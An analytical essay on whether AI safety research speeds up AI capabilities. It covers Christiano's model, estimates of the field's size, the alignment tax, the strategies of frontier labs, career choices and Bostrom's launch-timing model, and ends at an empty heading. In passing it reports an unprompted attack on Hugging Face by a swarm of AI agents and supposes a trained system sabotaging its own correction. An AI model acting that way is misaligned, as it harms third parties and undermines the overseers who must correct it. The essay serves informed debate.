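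Conjecture warns that small speed-ups will quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismisses her own. Christiano's model already accounts for this, because *A* covers the whole safety community, whose safety gains also add up.

The model leaves out other harms. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* lists several. For example, a busy safety field may give decision-makers a false sense of security, and researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and their employers. The field might also make more people want to work on capabilities. None of these harms comes from a technical result, so a low value of *B* doesn't rule them out.

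Christiano suspects that many critics' real objection is that the supposed safety research doesn't make anything safer. If they are right, the research would be a waste of time even if it had no side effects. He would rather they argued directly about whether it improves safety.

### How large the safety field is

Christiano's range for *A* was reasonable when he proposed it. Hobbhahn and Räuker's figure for 2021, about 1 paper in 100, is close to its lower end. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a research-tracking project called the Emerging Technology Observatory, used a trained classifier and a very broad definition of safety research, and found about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, around 2 per cent of all AI research. They averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so safety research received roughly 3.5 per cent of the citations. This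 somewhat supports Hobbhahn and Räuker's suspicion that the field has more influence than its size suggests, although a citation doesn't show that a paper sped anything up.

The share has grown since then. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 0.3 per cent of the 2019 papers as AI safety and 8.3 per cent of the 2026 papers, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022.

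The 8.3 per cent figure is probably too high for Christiano's purpose, because it includes papers with little bearing on existential risk. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the project could retrieve, 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Counting only those papers lowers the share to about 1.3 per cent. That is a lower bound, since the project thinks it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. Both figures are within Christiano's range of 1 to 10 per cent.

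However, the total number of AI papers may be the wrong comparison, because Expert 6 doesn't think most academic machine learning removes obstacles to AGI. If only a fifth of the non-safety papers did, the share would rise from 1.3 to about 6 per cent on the narrow count, and from 8.3 to about 31 per cent on the broad one. But conference papers exclude the capabilities research that companies keep private, and counting it would lower the share.

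A larger safety field doesn't necessarily have worse side effects per unit of benefit. If the number of safety researchers doubles, *A* roughly doubles, but a month of their combined work is worth more, so *C* falls. The two changes cancel out unless the new researchers are less productive than the old ones.

So *A* is uncertain by a factor of about ten, and the estimates of *B* differ by a factor of a hundred. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defends his own most disputed work, gives two general reasons for a low *B*: safety researchers aren't trying to speed up AI, and each extra person adds less when so many already work on the same problems. He accepts that the details of a particular case can outweigh these reasons. Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey similarly argues that one person adds little, since around 6,000 authors attended one of the leading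 conferences in 2021 and one more would have raised the number by 1/6,000.

Expert 9 in effect replies that averages mislead, because a few top researchers and engineers account for a large part of all progress. The mix of topics also matters. About a fifth of the safety papers in the conference data are on alignment training, which changes how a model behaves and can easily make it more useful, while only 27 of the 2,328 are on the abstract theory of agents. *B* is probably close to zero for most safety projects and very high for a few. Christiano's 10 per cent may therefore be a fair average for the field but a poor guide for someone who has just found an unusually good training method.

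### Adoption and the alignment tax

Hobbhahn and Räuker argue that the gain in performance is an advantage because it helps with adoption. If most developers and users care a lot about performance and little about safety, an aligned system must perform well to spread. A researcher whose method makes a model both safer and better at its tasks wouldn't need to persuade anyone to use it.

The argument fails if alignment always makes systems worse. Hobbhahn and Räuker cite a dilemma that suggests it might. Developers could build a safety scheme into training from the start, but the scheme would replace some of the newest algorithms and training environments with weaker ones, and the most powerful systems will probably need the newest. Or they could train a powerful system first and align it afterwards. That system would be competitive, but it might already have goals of its own and sabotage the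 correction. Developers today mostly take the second approach, applying RLHF after the main training.

The alignment tax is the loss from making a system aligned. *Alignment Tax*, a LessWrong reference page, counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lower performance as part of it. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. *Alignment tax*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax, such as persuading companies or getting them to coordinate, and reducing it by developing algorithms that are easier to align. The adoption argument favours reducing the tax because that requires much less goodwill from companies.

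The forum post *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax by its effect on a company's finances over the next 3 to 12 months. It calls the opposite case, in which investing in alignment makes the company money, an "alignment windfall". Companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so a safety researcher can change their choices by finding and publicising a new windfall.

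AE Studio expects such cases to be common, and thinks the old prediction of a large alignment tax looks increasingly unlikely. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, written partly for policymakers who associate safety with delay, compares alignment to the design of the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first thought the F-16's designers were naive to focus on low weight and manoeuvrability, but both turned out to be advantages. On its website, AE Studio also argues that if an AI system keeps learning after deployment, further improvement will tend to remove alignment that makes the system less capable, but will preserve alignment that makes it more capable.

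The evidence for this is thin. AE Studio's best-known example of a negative tax is RLHF, but its website now lists RLHF among the methods that shape a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model. By the company's account, developers gained performance from something that isn't really alignment. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, has suggested a better candidate, an AI agent whose own goals include the goals of others. He conjectures that this design would have a negative tax because many social skills may depend on it. If he is right, it would be a real case of alignment that improves performance.

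A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* shows that whether a safety measure has a negative tax depends on what it is compared with. Suppose developers give an AI agent the ability to predict the consequences of its actions. They can have it check whether an action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. An agent that makes both checks may outperform one that makes neither, because the ability to predict makes it more useful. But it will be slightly slower than an agent that checks only whether the action will work, so the ethical check has a small positive tax. Adoption depends on this second comparison, because a competitor can copy the check for whether an action will work and leave out the ethical check.

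The adoption argument also strengthens the main objection to the view. If companies adopt a safety method because it makes their products better, those products will earn more money, some of which will pay for the next generation of models. Critics of RLHF say this happened with ChatGPT. Expert 8, who is generally relaxed about side effects, adds that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous, because it may hide signs of future problems or lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have considered too risky.

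This objection affects Christiano's estimate in two places. A method that helps sell products will have a higher *B* than one that only interests researchers. His reduction to below 30 per cent also becomes doubtful. He based it on the other causes of progress, but profitable products add to those causes by bringing in money for hardware, giving companies experience and attracting skilled people. So a defender of the side-effects view can't easily claim both that companies will rush to adopt a method and that the same method will have a negligible effect on AI progress. The defender's best case is a method with a tax close to zero, which companies have little reason to refuse and which gives them little help in building stronger systems.

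### Working rules

People who accept some acceleration still need a way to decide how much is too much. The most detailed proposal comes from Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey, who roughly agrees that, on average, capabilities work is bad because it brings AGI closer, but finds this too crude to be very useful. Expert 6 would ask six questions about a project.

| Question | What Expert 6 takes into account |
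|---|---|
| Does it bring AGI closer directly? | Work that makes it cheaper to train large models with an understanding of the world probably does, whether through better architectures, training algorithms or hardware. It matters less if others are doing similar work, or if the result suits only today's systems. |
| Does it draw others in? | It may lead others to invest in the same obstacles or pay for larger training runs. Depending on how researchers present it, it may also interest people in alignment. |
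| Does it change the pace near AGI? | Higher spending now may leave less room for a sudden rise later. |
| Does it change the risk of misalignment? | Some work makes a model more useful without giving it a better understanding of the world, which many people see as a main source of the risk. |
| Does it help alignment research? | Stronger models make some experiments possible and may be able to do alignment research themselves. |
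| How will people use and disclose it? | Limits on use or publication can prevent much of the harm, but they can fail, and they also reduce the benefit. |

Expert 6 calls research that removes a plausible obstacle to AGI "AGI-bottleneck" work, and thinks that publishing it is probably harmful on balance, though not obviously so. Expert 6 therefore advises researchers to avoid such work unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, even if it offers a good career opportunity. If a project aims at alignment but also affects a bottleneck, the researcher should discuss it with others before starting. Work that has little to do with AGI, such as applying machine learning to a practical problem, needs less scrutiny, and students should mostly choose the projects that will teach them the most.

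For the researcher with the new training method, the risk of acceleration depends largely on when in training the method applies. If it adjusts a finished model, it mainly helps the model use what it has already learned, so it isn't bottleneck work in Expert 6's sense. She should then worry more that better products will attract investment. If the method makes the initial training cheaper, she would need a strong safety case or strict limits on who learns about it.

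Expert 6 expects most of these discussions to end with a decision to go ahead, because a single project that isn't trying to speed up AI will have little effect on its pace compared with the many that are. So it matters whom the researcher asks. Expert 1 has noticed that people at companies advancing capabilities tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributes much of this to wishful thinking and conformity. The researcher would do better to include someone who works outside these companies.

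Other experts in the survey discuss disclosure and employment. Expert 11 says that someone whose insight would bring AGI forward by six months should probably not even tell her employer. Expert 3 doubts teams that promise to become secretive when it matters, because they usually publish enough hints beforehand for others to follow. Expert 10, who thinks effective altruists worry too much about speeding up AI, advises employees to track what their company is doing, object when uncomfortable, and avoid financial commitments that would make it hard to leave.

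### Telling safety from capabilities

All such rules are hard to apply if it is unclear which research counts as safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that no widely accepted standard defines what the field includes, and the analysis of conference papers describes its own boundary as fuzzy. Expert 8 lists interpretability, robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs), the alignment of current models and the ability to handle unfamiliar data as areas that plausibly advance both safety and capabilities. Some of these areas were on the edge of the safety field a few years earlier. Expert 8 expects the same shift in areas that now look like capabilities work, such as systems that learn continuously, and would like more people who worry about AI risk to become expert in those areas.

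Expert 2 defends one such mixed area, amplification, in which people use AI assistance to do or judge tasks too hard for them alone. Expert 2 thinks a complete solution to alignment will involve work like this, so researchers who stick to the purer areas will leave part of the problem unsolved. Expert 9 accepts this overlap but says that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and only by accident when it does. If so, the overlap is a reason to tolerate some side effects of alignment research, but not a reason to work on capabilities in the hope that safety will benefit.

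The difficulty causes problems for both sides. Opponents of acceleration can't enforce a ban on capabilities work by relying on how projects are labeled. They would have to either forbid much of the research that even Expert 9 finds promising or examine the effects of each project, as Expert 6 does. Their demand for an overwhelming case still matters when those effects remain unclear, because a researcher who accepts it holds back, while one who follows Expert 6 usually goes ahead.

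Defenders of the side-effects view can't rely too much on the overlap either. If safety research and capabilities research were the same, *B* would be 1, and at the upper end of Christiano's range for *A* the harm would equal the benefit before his corrections. Ordinary capabilities researchers would also advance safety as fast as safety researchers do, and since there are far more of them, the safety researchers would hardly be needed. The view makes sense only if safety research does considerably more for safety than ordinary AI research does. Christiano accepts this requirement in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he says that progress on RLHF doesn't automatically count as progress on alignment, and that alignment researchers should be able to argue that their work helps address an important way AI systems could fail. The researcher with the new training method can try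 to meet that standard without first deciding whether her method is safety or capabilities research.

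## Advancing the frontier in order to control it

People who hold the control view want safety-minded developers to speed up AI on purpose. By control they mean a say over who gets leading AI and how people use it, not technical containment, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if its goals are bad. They would want the researcher with the new training method to keep it inside a safety-minded company, so that the company's models pull ahead of its competitors'.

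A lead doesn't reduce risk by itself. Defenders of the view have described several ways to use a lead. These rest on different assumptions, so one can fail while another works.

### How a lead could reduce risk

The most direct way to use a lead is to withhold the strongest models from people who would use them carelessly. This works only while those people can't buy or build something nearly as good, so the lead must be large and the developer must prevent theft and imitation. The developer must also identify careless users in advance and be able to afford the lost sales. The crudest version is to withhold the models from everyone. Anthropic did this with the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, kept for safety research, and released only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

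A developer could instead grant access only to buyers who adopt certain safety practices. Hobbhahn and Räuker imagine other companies changing their missions to get access. Such a condition works only if buyers badly need the model and the seller can check what they do. A new mission statement would be poor evidence of a change in conduct, because companies can easily rewrite one. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings (Fortune, 2026), and the latest version no longer mentions safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording reflects the same goal.

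A leader may also influence competitors who want nothing from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes how recruitment drives it. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and other developers can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

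This reduces risk only if competitors copy the substance of the practice and the leader keeps to it when it becomes expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the mechanism but sees a possible flaw. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them, which could mislead other companies about what attracts talent.

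The leader's example may also make laws easier to pass, since companies can hardly call a rule unworkable when one of the strongest companies already follows it. Amodei's essay combines proposals for legislation with steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily. For this approach to work, lawmakers must be willing to regulate and must not simply let the leader write rules that suit it. Governments could use a lead in a similar way. OpenAI's policy director, Clark (2018), told the US Congress that leading AI development would let the country coordinate the global response to the technology.

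Working at the frontier may also help a company recruit talented people. A reader of Hobbhahn and Räuker's post expected the best junior researchers to go wherever the technology is most exciting, and wondered whether the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind found it easier to recruit people who had not started out worried about safety. Such recruits reduce risk only if they would otherwise have done less useful or more harmful work, and if the company puts them on safety. Anthropic has recently moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). So a company can move its capabilities staff to safety, but they speed up AI until it does.

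### Spending the lead

A developer that is ahead can also pause before a dangerous step and use the time for safety work. Suppose it is *L* months ahead of its competitors when it builds a system that would be dangerous to release. It can keep the system internal and study it for up to *L* months before they catch up. But the developer's earlier successes let competitors reach this point *a* months sooner than they otherwise would have, because competitors copied its ideas and investors gave them more money.

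Expert 3's example in the 80,000 Hours survey makes it possible to compare the gain with the loss. In that example, alignment research goes twice as fast when researchers have AGI to study. If a share *s* of all alignment researchers work for the leader, then holding the system back for *L* months yields extra progress equal to *s* × *L* months of ordinary research by the whole field. If everything goes the same way after the competitors catch up, the plan helps only if

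*s* × *L* > *a*

A leader with a quarter of the world's alignment researchers and a 12-month lead gains the equivalent of three months of alignment work by the whole field. If it sped up its competitors by four months, the field will have made less progress on alignment by the time they catch up than it would have without the leader. The result also assumes that the leader recognises the dangerous step before taking it and doesn't use its lead to build something even stronger.

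Anthropic is trying a modest version of this. Mynavi News reports that the company moved the start of the main training run for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. It will delay further if the improvements aren't good enough by then. It is also testing a rule that for 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model, nobody may use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security researchers may use the model during that time if the company has found it safe for internal use.

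Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’* that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A wait that applies to everyone doesn't use up anyone's lead, so it could last longer than any one company could wait alone without falling behind.

### A seat at the table

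If the leading developers agreed to slow down together, none of them would need to be far ahead to gain time for safety work. Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks that the risk people can still influence depends mainly on whether the first two to five laboratories to develop transformative AI deal in good faith with one another and with the public. If they do, they can agree on norms and prevent many smaller laboratories from forming and doing something rash.

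Expert 11 would accept capabilities work if it improved relations between laboratories enough, and suggests a way to measure the improvement. If an employee, without deceiving anyone, got laboratory A to lower by 1 per cent its estimate of the probability that laboratory B would turn against it after reaching transformative AI first, Expert 11 would consider that a significant contribution. A reduction of 0.1 per cent might be too small to justify capabilities work, while 10 per cent would be more than enough. Expert 11 thinks people who can't judge such effects should probably stay out of capabilities research altogether. That would exclude many applicants, because laboratories don't publish how much they trust each other.

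The argument assumes that the developers will negotiate, that a place in the talks depends on having leading models, and that a safety-minded participant would change what the developers agree to. An agreement may also face legal obstacles. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that some of the forms of coordination that would slow progress most are legally challenging and need government support.

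### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI based its early strategy on the control view. In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, and that advocacy for safety and good policy alone would not be enough. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

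The Charter also contains a promise intended to prevent a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the promise doesn't cover careless ones, so OpenAI would still race against the developers it had most reason to fear. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists this promise alongside a cap on shareholders' returns and control by a non-profit, all intended to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

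In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a different reason for building frontier AI. He warns that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, and says OpenAI's goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He says the company is buying huge amounts of computing power to make AI cheap and prosperity universal. He also defends iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each one. He says OpenAI discovered this strategy after worrying about releasing its 2019 model GPT-2, a worry he now calls misplaced.

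OpenAI once wanted to lead so that it could influence how AGI was deployed, but Altman now wants to build AGI so that no small group, presumably including OpenAI, has too much influence over it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also describes OpenAI's new principles as more political than its Charter. These principles are hard to reconcile with refusing careless people access, although OpenAI can still limit what a widely available model will do for them.

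*Our principles* doesn't repeat the promise to stop competing, but Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to sufficiently solve serious problems before going further. This cooperation could also apply to careless competitors, but he doesn't specify what would trigger it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

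### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's original argument was closer to the side-effects view. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. It argues that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to learn how methods behave as models grow. It also argues that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to provide convincing evidence. Anthropic adds that buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because some of this research requires developing the models in-house.

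Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off between speeding up dangerous technology and leaving the most careful researchers far behind the frontier. It chose to keep most of its capabilities research unpublished and to be careful about showing what its models could do. It also planned to commit to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. If alignment turned out to be practically impossible, it would gather the evidence and warn the world.

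This argument supported having frontier models but offered little support for leading. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the designer and researcher Matuschak found it unpersuasive, partly for this reason. He saw no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or discussion of the incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face.

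Amodei's Race to the Top answers the first of these objections. By 2026 he was justifying Anthropic mainly by its effect on the whole industry, and claiming that the total risk from AI could be lower with the company than without it. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

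Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, a point Mowshowitz emphasizes. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice, and draws competitors into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best practice is woefully inadequate, especially since the company could set an example from second place. To answer him, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence of being first is worth the extra acceleration. Amodei writes that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, but he doesn't separate what the company achieved by leading from what it could have achieved by following closely.

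Amodei has also changed his mind about speed, and in September 2026 he called for slower progress in capabilities. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and that July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face without being asked to. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of models then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely.

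That comparison is in tension with *Core views*, which in the same year stressed how much safety researchers needed the frontier models of the day. The two are compatible if those models were useful for developing methods but too weak to reveal the worst problems. In that case, Amodei's reasoning implies that acceleration was acceptable early on but is dangerous now, so he partly supports the timing view.

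Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share prospectus in October and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the company would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the industry. He also found that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. The delay to January, announced a month later, went further than he had expected, but it is still short, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

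### Christiano's verdict and Conjecture's reply

Christiano generally thinks that accelerating AI is bad, but he takes seriously the argument that safety-conscious people could gain influence by doing it. In his 2023 comment under Conjecture's post, he judged that OpenAI was probably harmful on balance for existential safety, though he said this wasn't obvious. He thought Anthropic could do more good than harm much more easily, because it sped up AI much less than OpenAI did and had a more credible claim to be safer than the alternatives. Anthropic's expected effect seemed good to him, but its plan made him uneasy, partly for Conjecture's reasons and partly because of wider moral intuitions, and he would not have followed it himself.

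Conjecture asked how he could think the plan good and still refuse to pursue it. It thought a plan that causes such unease and brings AI closer should be presumed bad until the people carrying it out prove otherwise. It asked OpenAI in particular to explain concretely how acceleration helps humanity. A newcomer to the field added that Anthropic's reasoning was completely illegible from outside, and that all they could see was a company building systems like ChatGPT and doing some safety research.

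Christiano's two judgements are consistent. He may have moral objections that an estimate of consequences leaves out, or he may not trust his estimate enough to act on it. If he doesn't trust it, other people also have reason to hesitate, and Conjecture's demand for proof becomes more reasonable.

His comparison of the companies is also out of date. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the AI race. If Karpf is right, Anthropic can no longer claim that it accelerates AI much less than OpenAI does, and more of its defence depends on being safer. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that some critics go further and accuse Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would never push the frontier.

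### Private work only

Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey would allow some capabilities work, but on conditions that neither company meets. The team must work strictly in private, understand the danger, and be able to refrain from deploying an unsafe system. It must also notice if its system is unsafe, which Expert 3 considers much harder than trying to make it safe.

Anthropic's refusal to publish most of its capabilities research meets part of the first condition. But Anthropic also sells its models, and each release shows competitors what is possible. A company that kept everything private would have no customers to pay for frontier training and less opportunity to influence the industry by example. So Expert 3's conditions allow a company to use a lead for safety work, but mostly rule out the Race to the Top. Expert 3 thinks even a very private team would probably use up time that alignment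 research needs. The clear exception is an advance in capabilities that follows necessarily from progress on the slowest parts of alignment.

### Who holds the power

Anyone who can decide who gets leading AI has great power, even if they use it well. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and to entrusting Amodei with so much power. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), points out that people who buy Anthropic's shares will have no voice in how the company is run and must trust its seven founders to do the right thing for humanity. The company also has a trust meant to protect its mission, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

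Amodei replies that governments should be able to block dangerous training and releases, and that independent evaluators inside the companies should check the companies' claims. This would limit his own power as well as his competitors'. It is a good answer for a company that leads in order to raise standards, since such a company already wants everyone to face the same rules. But until lawmakers adopt such rules, the founders decide what to train and release. Altman replies that AI should be spread as widely as possible. This would reduce the concentration of power more directly, but would give up much of the control that OpenAI originally sought.

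The plan also assumes that the people in the lead keep the values that were supposed to make them safer. Expert 4 in the survey would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends with its researchers, came to admire the systems, and ended up believing that the risk is overblown. That person might never have heard an argument for this view that would have convinced them when they joined. Expert 4 therefore advises people who take these jobs to stay friends with people who worry about AI risk and to keep reading about it.

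Amodei answers the charge that money will corrupt Anthropic's judgement by saying that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it does this only sometimes, and that outsiders can't always tell whether a choice was free or forced.

### Taking a job at a frontier company

These disagreements matter to anyone deciding whether to work for one of the companies. 80,000 Hours published advice on such jobs in June 2023 and revised it substantially in 2024, after events had made it more worried about frontier companies. It thinks a responsible company at the frontier could be a huge force for good, for instance by setting safety standards or warning others of dangers it finds in its own systems. It also thinks most jobs at these companies speed up AI, and that this may be their main effect.

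80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs in safety research, governance and information security, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It thinks avoiding other jobs is reasonable if a primary effect of the work is to accelerate AI, but allows exceptions. Like Expert 6, it is more concerned about training large models than about changes to finished ones. It says the skills and contacts someone gains early in their career can matter more than the direct effect of the work. But it warns that high pay can make people stay too long, and that the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a main reason to join.

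It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that offers a person a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that the company is short of talent. If the work is harmful, the person hired would therefore probably do more harm than the next candidate.

Mowshowitz told an 80,000 Hours interviewer that this advice was "very wrong". He considers it acceptable to take a safety job at a frontier company if the applicant has checked that the research is real and won't end up advancing capabilities, but not to take a capabilities job to gain skills or influence. He said that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways, and that nobody who shares his view of the risk should become one of them. He added that they can learn about AI in plenty of other places.

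The two sides agree about most safety jobs, and both would turn down many capabilities jobs. They disagree about whether someone may do harmful work temporarily in order to do better work later. Expert 1 in the survey thinks this is usually acceptable for junior employees, because what they learn probably outweighs the harm they do, but would rule out some senior jobs, such as raising money or creating excitement about a company's results, unless the applicant really supports the company. Expert 4 favours very senior jobs over junior ones for people who want to argue for safety inside a company, because senior staff have more influence.

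By Mowshowitz's numbers, if 2,000 people produced all frontier progress in equal shares, each would account for about four hours of a year's progress, and if there were only 500, about 18 hours. These are averages, so a beginner would contribute less and a star researcher more. Whether better training justifies speeding up progress by a few hours depends on how much that time is worth. Someone who expects to spend decades on safety may think it does. But the plan fails if she stays in the capabilities job or comes to share her employer's optimism, as 80,000 Hours and Expert 4 warn can happen.

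Expert 9 advises applicants to look at the team as well as the company, since some companies known for capabilities have teams that care about alignment, and some that talk a lot about safety have large teams working on acceleration. A commenter on the interview recommended checking the project too. Another replied that safety work matters only if the companies use its results. By that standard, the researcher with the new training method may have a good reason to work at a frontier company if her employer will let her study how safe the method makes its models and will act on what she finds.

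## Faster AI as a good, and faster AI at the right time

Supporters of the control view accept faster AI because they want influence over it. Two other positions allow people to speed up AI on purpose regardless of who is in the lead. On the sooner-is-better view, AI's early arrival is good in itself. On the timing view, acceleration can help at one stage of AI development and harm at another. The two views sometimes recommend the same thing, but supporters of the timing view usually want to slow down in the last stage before very powerful AI.

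Some people who don't expect alignment to be solved in time still want AI sooner because they fear other dangers more. A commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* asks what follows if the chance of catastrophe without AGI is greater than 11 per cent, and mentions war, nuclear proliferation and easier access to bioweapons. But a delay exposes people to these dangers only for as long as it lasts. If the 11 per cent is spread evenly over a century, each year of delay adds about 0.12 percentage points of risk, so using that year for safety work would reduce the total risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

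### Bostrom's case for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could be catastrophic, so his recent defence of faster AI surprised some of his readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

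He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years more. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

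(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety work lowers the risk. Another year is worth waiting for if it prevents more expected deaths from AI than it costs in ordinary deaths. His equations imply that the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

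*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *P* is about 19 per cent. A 50 per cent risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that *P* is 69 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk is already low enough to launch at once.

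Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the paper as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing despite a non-zero chance of human extinction. This is too mild a description of a model that can favour launching at even odds. The result does depend on the other assumptions, however. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these best delays for an initial risk of 50 per cent:

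| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| As above, and life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| As above, and extra years matter less in a longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

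Bostrom says such changes don't overturn his basic result that long delays are rarely best. That is fair when safety work is fast. When it is slow, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, and nobody knows how fast safety work will be.

His more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest early in the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that.

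Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and a decision-maker can choose both the date of AGI and the length of the pause. The best plan is then to get AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, which at these rates would leave an extinction risk of about 26 per cent. Waiting the five years first and then pausing for the same time would reduce it to about 20 per cent. The best plan therefore saves five years but adds six percentage points of extinction risk. If the risk starts at 80 per cent, the best launch date is 2.2 years after AGI would have arrived anyway.

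Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before fully deploying it. His reason for hurrying comes from the sooner-is-better view, but the advice is a version of the timing view. It works only if most useful safety work can't be done until AGI exists. Soares's four 25-year problems would still be unsolved after a pause of 1.3 years.

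The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. With that lower rate, the same formula puts the launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so over a long wait the right figure is somewhere in between. Bostrom's general point still holds, but his delays should be longer.

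He considers another change to the death rate, a medical breakthrough against ageing before AGI is deployed, and agrees that it could justify waiting much longer. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a comparison between superintelligence now and death within a few decades.

### Counting only existing people

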